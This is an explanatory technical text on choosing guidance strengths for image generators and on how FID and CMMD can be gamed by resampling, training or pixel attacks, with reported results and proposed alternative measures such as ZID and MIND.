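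In the experiment most like class guidance, Barthakur and colleagues used a face-recognition network to steer generated faces towards a particular person. They chose the strength for the constant-guidance comparison using the same network's average score on 20 pictures, then used the network again to measure success. This is the circular evaluation that Lee and Lee warned about. With 100 steps, the learned schedule improved the distance to the target face, as measured by the network, from 0.376 to 0.324, and FID from 73.60 to 71.33. But they computed FID with only 100 generated faces, so a difference of about two points is weak evidence that the faces became more realistic.

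A safer approach is to include realism in the quantity that the schedule optimises. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, learn the strengths by minimising

−λ · (average log-probability of the class) + (KL divergence of the generated images from the model's data distribution)

The first term rewards images that fit the class, and the second penalises moving away from the data. Both are estimated from the diffusion model's own predictions, so neither an outside classifier nor FID influences the training. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A schedule is trained for each of several values of λ, and accuracy is plotted against FID, as in step 4 of the procedure above.

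For DiT on ImageNet, with 10,000 images per setting, these were the lowest-FID results for each method:

| Method | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | 5.79 | 84.9% |
| C²FG, a preset schedule | 5.55 | 86.3% |
| Guidance in the middle of sampling only | 5.33 | 85.2% |
| Learned schedule | 5.29 | 85.7% |

All three varying schedules beat the constant weight on both measures, and the learned schedule beats guidance in the middle of sampling on both, which leaves the learned schedule and C²FG. A minimum accuracy of 85% would select the learned schedule and a minimum of 86% would select C²FG, but the data can't support so fine a distinction. The gap between their accuracies is roughly one standard error, which is about half a percentage point with 10,000 images if the samples are independent.

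## How FID and CMMD are gamed in their turn

Choosing a guidance strength by FID or CMMD makes that measure a target, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Researchers have optimised FID, some to expose its weaknesses and others to train better generators. They selected among finished images, retrained the generator or changed pixels directly. With each method, FID sometimes improved while the pictures stayed the same or got worse.

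### Choosing among finished images

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, lowered FID without altering a single picture. They used StyleGAN2, a GAN, trained on the face photographs of a collection called FFHQ, and followed these steps:

1. Generate 250,000 faces and compute the Inception features of each.
2. Give every face a weight, and compute FID from the weighted mean and covariance.
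3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower FID, for about 100,000 steps.
4. Draw 50,000 faces at random, using the weights as probabilities.

The faces looked much the same after FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a drop that would normally count as a breakthrough. Visibly flawed faces were about as common among those with the highest weights as among those with the lowest.

This happens because ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception labels portraits by other objects in them, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. Heatmaps showed that FID was most sensitive, on average, to areas outside the face. Much of the gain came from making the predicted classes occur together as often in the generated faces as in the real ones.

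One could object that the resampled set really is a better match, since a faithful generator should put bow ties on the right share of people. But other feature extractors found much less improvement:

| Feature extractor | Fréchet distance before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV, trained without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
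| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

On four other image collections, the CLIP distance fell by 5% to 11%. It does respond to real improvements, falling by about 40% in another comparison by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues in which the pictures were visibly better.

Optimising the weights only for FID also lowered other distances that use Inception's features, so changing the formula while keeping those features gave no protection. On the same faces, KID fell by 87.5% and a distance with a Gaussian kernel by 88.1%.

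The same distortion can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, which was trained using an ImageNet classifier's features, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, although its faces were more distorted. StyleGAN2 correctly scored better on the CLIP distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that using an ImageNet classifier during sampling, as in classifier guidance, can also make FID unreliable.

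### Training the generator on FID

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used the Fréchet distance as a training loss. The obstacle had been sample size, because FID needs tens of thousands of images and a training step can handle only about a thousand. They solved this by keeping running averages of the features and of their products, from which the mean and covariance follow:

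new average = 0.999 · old average + 0.001 · average over the current batch

The loss is the distance computed from these averages, and its gradient passes only through the current batch of 1,024 images.

They also needed a way to compare distances from different extractors, which have very different scales. They divided each distance by the one that real validation photographs get:

ratio = distance(generated, training photographs) / distance(validation photographs, training photographs)

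Real validation photographs score 1 by definition. The overall measure, FDr⁶, averages this ratio over six extractors: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The table shows results for pMF-B, a small model that makes each picture in a single pass through the network.

| Extractors used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
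| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features reduced FID to less than half the value for real photographs but barely changed the CLIP ratio. Yang and colleagues judged the resulting pictures better than the original model's, but they saw better object structure in pictures from models trained on newer extractors such as SigLIP2. Training on SigLIP2 gave the worst FID in the table, so choosing among these models by FID would have missed the better ones.

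The results were worse for JiT-B, a model that normally needs up to 200 passes per picture. Yang and colleagues used the Inception distance to retrain it to work in one. FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, while FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. Working in a single pass may explain some of the decline, but FID did not detect it.

A stress test on pMF-B optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The Inception Score reached 660, and FID was 2.09, still better than the original model's 3.31. But the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

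FDr⁶ can be over-optimised too. Three of its six extractors were used in the combined training run, so the average partly measures what the training optimised. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the other three separately. Combined training cut JiT-B's FDr⁶ by 65%, but cut the average over the three unused extractors by only 44%.

Gao and colleagues call this kind of over-optimisation "Fréchet hacking". They tracked JiT-B as it trained on the Inception distance. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% but the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%, so anyone watching FID alone would have kept training.

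Their remedy adds an extractor that keeps changing during training. The generator's updates lower the distance measured with this extractor, and the extractor's updates raise it by finding remaining differences between real and generated images. The extractor could also raise the distance just by enlarging its features, because multiplying every feature by c multiplies the distance by c². To prevent this, they rescale the features so that those of real images always have mean 0 and variance close to 1 in every direction, which they call whitening.

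| Training of JiT-B | FID | FDr⁶ | Average over the three unused extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed extractors | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| Three fixed extractors, longer training | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| With an extra extractor, frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| With a changing extractor, no whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| With a changing extractor and whitening | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

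Neither longer training nor an extra frozen extractor helped, so the benefit seems to come from letting the extractor change. However, measured with the unused extractors, the pictures are still about six times as far from the training photographs as real photographs are. The method is also meant for training generators, not for comparing guidance strengths. A comparison needs a fixed scale, and this extractor changes during training.

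### Changing the pixels directly

Gao and colleagues also froze a generator and learned one noise pattern to add to every picture. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the pattern was clearly visible. Like the false texture v in the corgi example, the pattern fools the extractor, which here is Inception.

In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) started each picture from random pixels and took 100 gradient steps to bring its Inception features close to those of a real ImageNet photograph. The results still looked like random noise, but their FID against ImageNet was 1.05. The opposite attack, changing the pixel values of real photographs by at most 0.01, too little for people to see, raised FID from 0 to 7,929.

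They then replaced Inception with an adversarially trained version. With this robust FID, the invisible changes raised the distance only to 4.5. When they optimised noise images against the robust version itself, the lowest distance they reached was 340, compared with 198 for real photographs with the heaviest noise they tested.

Robust FID may be too insensitive for choosing settings, though. Alfarra and colleagues varied StyleGAN2's truncation value, which trades variety for cleaner faces. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered ordinary FID from 21.8 to 2.65, but robust FID only from 119.9 to 113.8. They consider the large change in ordinary FID a flaw, because the faces at 0.7 have fewer artefacts. But those faces are also less varied, and a distance between sets of images should reflect that.

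Chen started from noise and optimised 512 small pictures, about 6.3 million pixel values in all, until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. This requirement is looser than matching each picture to a particular photograph. The pictures were unrecognisable, yet their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of 512 held-out real photographs. The real photographs scored so badly because FID is strongly biased in such small samples.

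The noise images of Alfarra and colleagues expose a weakness in the extractor, which gives each one nearly the same features as a real photograph. Any formula applied to those features will therefore score the images as if they were real. With Chen's images, only the mean and covariance of the features match, so the weakness is in the formula, and a measure that compares the features in more detail can still detect them.

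### How much weaker a sweep is

| Experiment | What it can adjust | Amount of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep of guidance strengths | 1 number | 12 trials |
| Resampling faces | 250,000 weights | About 100,000 steps |
| Training pMF-B on FID | 118 million network parameters | About 60,000 steps |
| Turning noise into a low-FID picture | About 150,000 pixel values per picture | 100 steps per picture |

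The figure of 60,000 steps assumes that each of the 50 training epochs covered as many images as ImageNet contains.

A sweep can exploit FID far less than resampling can. In the StyleGAN2 experiments, repeated measurements of FID had a standard deviation of 0.04. If twelve settings were equally good, the best-scoring one would look only about 0.07 points better than average by luck, whereas resampling lowered FID by 3.5 points. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that FID gains from sweeps usually do correspond to better-looking results. Their evidence is informal and comes from conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models. They consider FID riskier for comparing different architectures or training methods.

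A sweep can still mislead when FID measures something other than what the user cares about. Lee and Kim point out that stronger classifier-free guidance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 steadily worsened FID against COCO while raising scores on ImageReward, the model of human preferences. They also cite a case in which tuning the sampler for the lowest FID led to the worst individual images. FID was not necessarily wrong in these cases, since scores for individual images ignore variety, but a user who cares mainly about single pictures would have chosen poor settings by relying on it.

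The number of trials also understates the optimisation pressure on FID when an ImageNet classifier guides the sampler, because following the classifier's gradient may already have exploited weaknesses that Inception shares. In the resampling experiment, weights optimised against Inception also cut the ResNet-50 distance by 37%. Guiding the sampler with a ResNet-50 could similarly lower FID, so a sweep may be choosing among images whose FID is already unfairly low.

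### Is CMMD safer?

CMMD is a better choice than FID when an ImageNet classifier guides the sampler. Distances based on CLIP remained reliable in the experiments on resampling and training, but those experiments optimised other feature extractors. They show that CLIP is a useful independent check, but they don't show that its distances would remain reliable if optimised directly.

The SigLIP2 results suggest what might happen if it were. Like CLIP, SigLIP2 learned from captioned images. Training pMF-B on SigLIP2 features cut the SigLIP2 ratio by 88%, from 31.03 to 3.61, but the CLIP ratio by only 53%. The pictures did improve, which makes SigLIP2 a better target than Inception, but the SigLIP2 ratio overstated the improvement.

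CMMD offers less protection against gaming than a Gaussian kernel could, because its standard kernel is so wide that the score depends almost entirely on each image set's average CLIP vector. If the two averages are equal, the other terms can add at most 0.1 to CMMD, however different the sets are. By comparison, the full and early-stopped versions of Muse differed by 0.23.

Matching the averages of CLIP's features requires matching 768 numbers, compared with about 2.1 million for FID's mean and covariance. Reweighting 250,000 faces to lower CMMD would therefore probably be easier than reweighting them to lower FID, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did. A narrower kernel would make this harder, but it would not stop an attack that gives each noise image the features of a real photograph. That attack needs only the feature extractor's gradient, which is available for CLIP as well as Inception.

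Some samplers already optimise an MMD. Mahdizadeh Sani, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *MMD Guidance*, replace the classifier's gradient with the gradient of this distance:

next image = ordinary denoising step − λ · ∇ MMD²(generated batch, reference images)

The gradient moves each generated image towards the reference images and away from the other generated images. In one example, 100 reference pictures of cats and dogs were enough to give the results a particular style.

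Measuring such images with the distance and references they were optimised for would mostly show that the optimisation worked. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues compute their distance on the diffusion model's own compressed version of each image, so CMMD, which uses CLIP features, remains a partly independent check. CMMD should use reference images that the sampler has not seen, because otherwise a sampler that copied its 100 references would score very well.

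### Proposed successors

Chen proposes a measure called ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic), which uses information that an MMD discards. An MMD adds the average similarity among the real images to the average similarity among the generated ones. ZID also measures the difference between these two averages, which shows whether the generated images are too similar to one another or too varied.

The corgi example shows why this helps. Real corgis follow N(1, 1), and the kernel has width 1.

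| Generated pictures | Squared Fréchet distance | Similarity among real pictures | Similarity among generated pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.577 | 0.816 | −0.239 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.577 | 0.426 | +0.151 |

The Fréchet distance is the same in both rows, but the sign of the difference separates lost variety from excess variety.

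The full measure works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity of images in three ways: with a wide Gaussian kernel, with a narrow one, and by ranking which images are most alike.
2. For each way, compute the difference between the two average similarities and a weighted sum of them, which gives six numbers.
3. Express each number as a distance from what one would expect if the labels "real" and "generated" were assigned at random.
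4. Combine the six into one score, in which a single extreme value is enough to give a high result.
5. Shuffle the labels many times and repeat the calculation, to find how often chance alone gives a score as high.

The noise images scored 17.2 on ZID, compared with 0.86 for held-out real photographs, and none of 499 shuffles produced a score as high as 17.2. In the 100 comparisons between a mild and a severe loss of variety, FID was right only 27 times, KID 64 times and ZID every time. In sweeps of classifier-free guidance, ZID's sign changed as the strength increased, indicating too much variety at low strengths and too little at high ones. A user could therefore use ZID at a single setting to decide whether to raise or lower the strength, which is not possible with FID or CMMD.

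But Chen designed both ZID and the tests, and optimised the noise images against FID, not ZID. When ZID uses Inception features, noise images with the features of real photographs should score well on it too. ZID's score also depends on the number of images, so it can compare settings only when every set is the same size.

In May 2026, Berthet and colleagues proposed the Monge Inception Distance (MIND). It uses sliced Wasserstein distances, which project the features onto many lines and compare how the two sets are spread along each one, so MIND is harder to fool by matching moments. Chen compared MIND and ZID on sets of 200 CIFAR-10 images. When the mean of the features shifted, MIND detected the change 93% of the time and ZID 91%. When their spread shrank by 5%, MIND detected it only 18% of the time and ZID 97%.

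Räisä and colleagues go further in a 2025 position paper, arguing that all current measures of fidelity and diversity are flawed. The evidence supports their claim for the measures that researchers have deliberately optimised. A flawed measure can still be a useful check if nothing has been optimised against it.

### Keeping the final check separate

People should not judge a generator by the measure or feature extractor they used to tune it. That rules out the guiding classifier and similar models. If they guide the sampler with a ResNet-50 and choose the guidance strength by DINOv2 distance, CMMD is a reasonable final check. If they choose the strength by CMMD, a distance based on SigLIP2 would be too similar to serve as the final check. Once they change a setting because of the final check, that check has become part of the tuning, and they need a new one.

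The final check should also include people looking at the pictures. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who compared grids of nine pictures without knowing which model had made them. The voters preferred real photographs even to the best-liked generator's pictures, although the generator had the better (lower) FID, 0.77 against 1.68 for the photographs.
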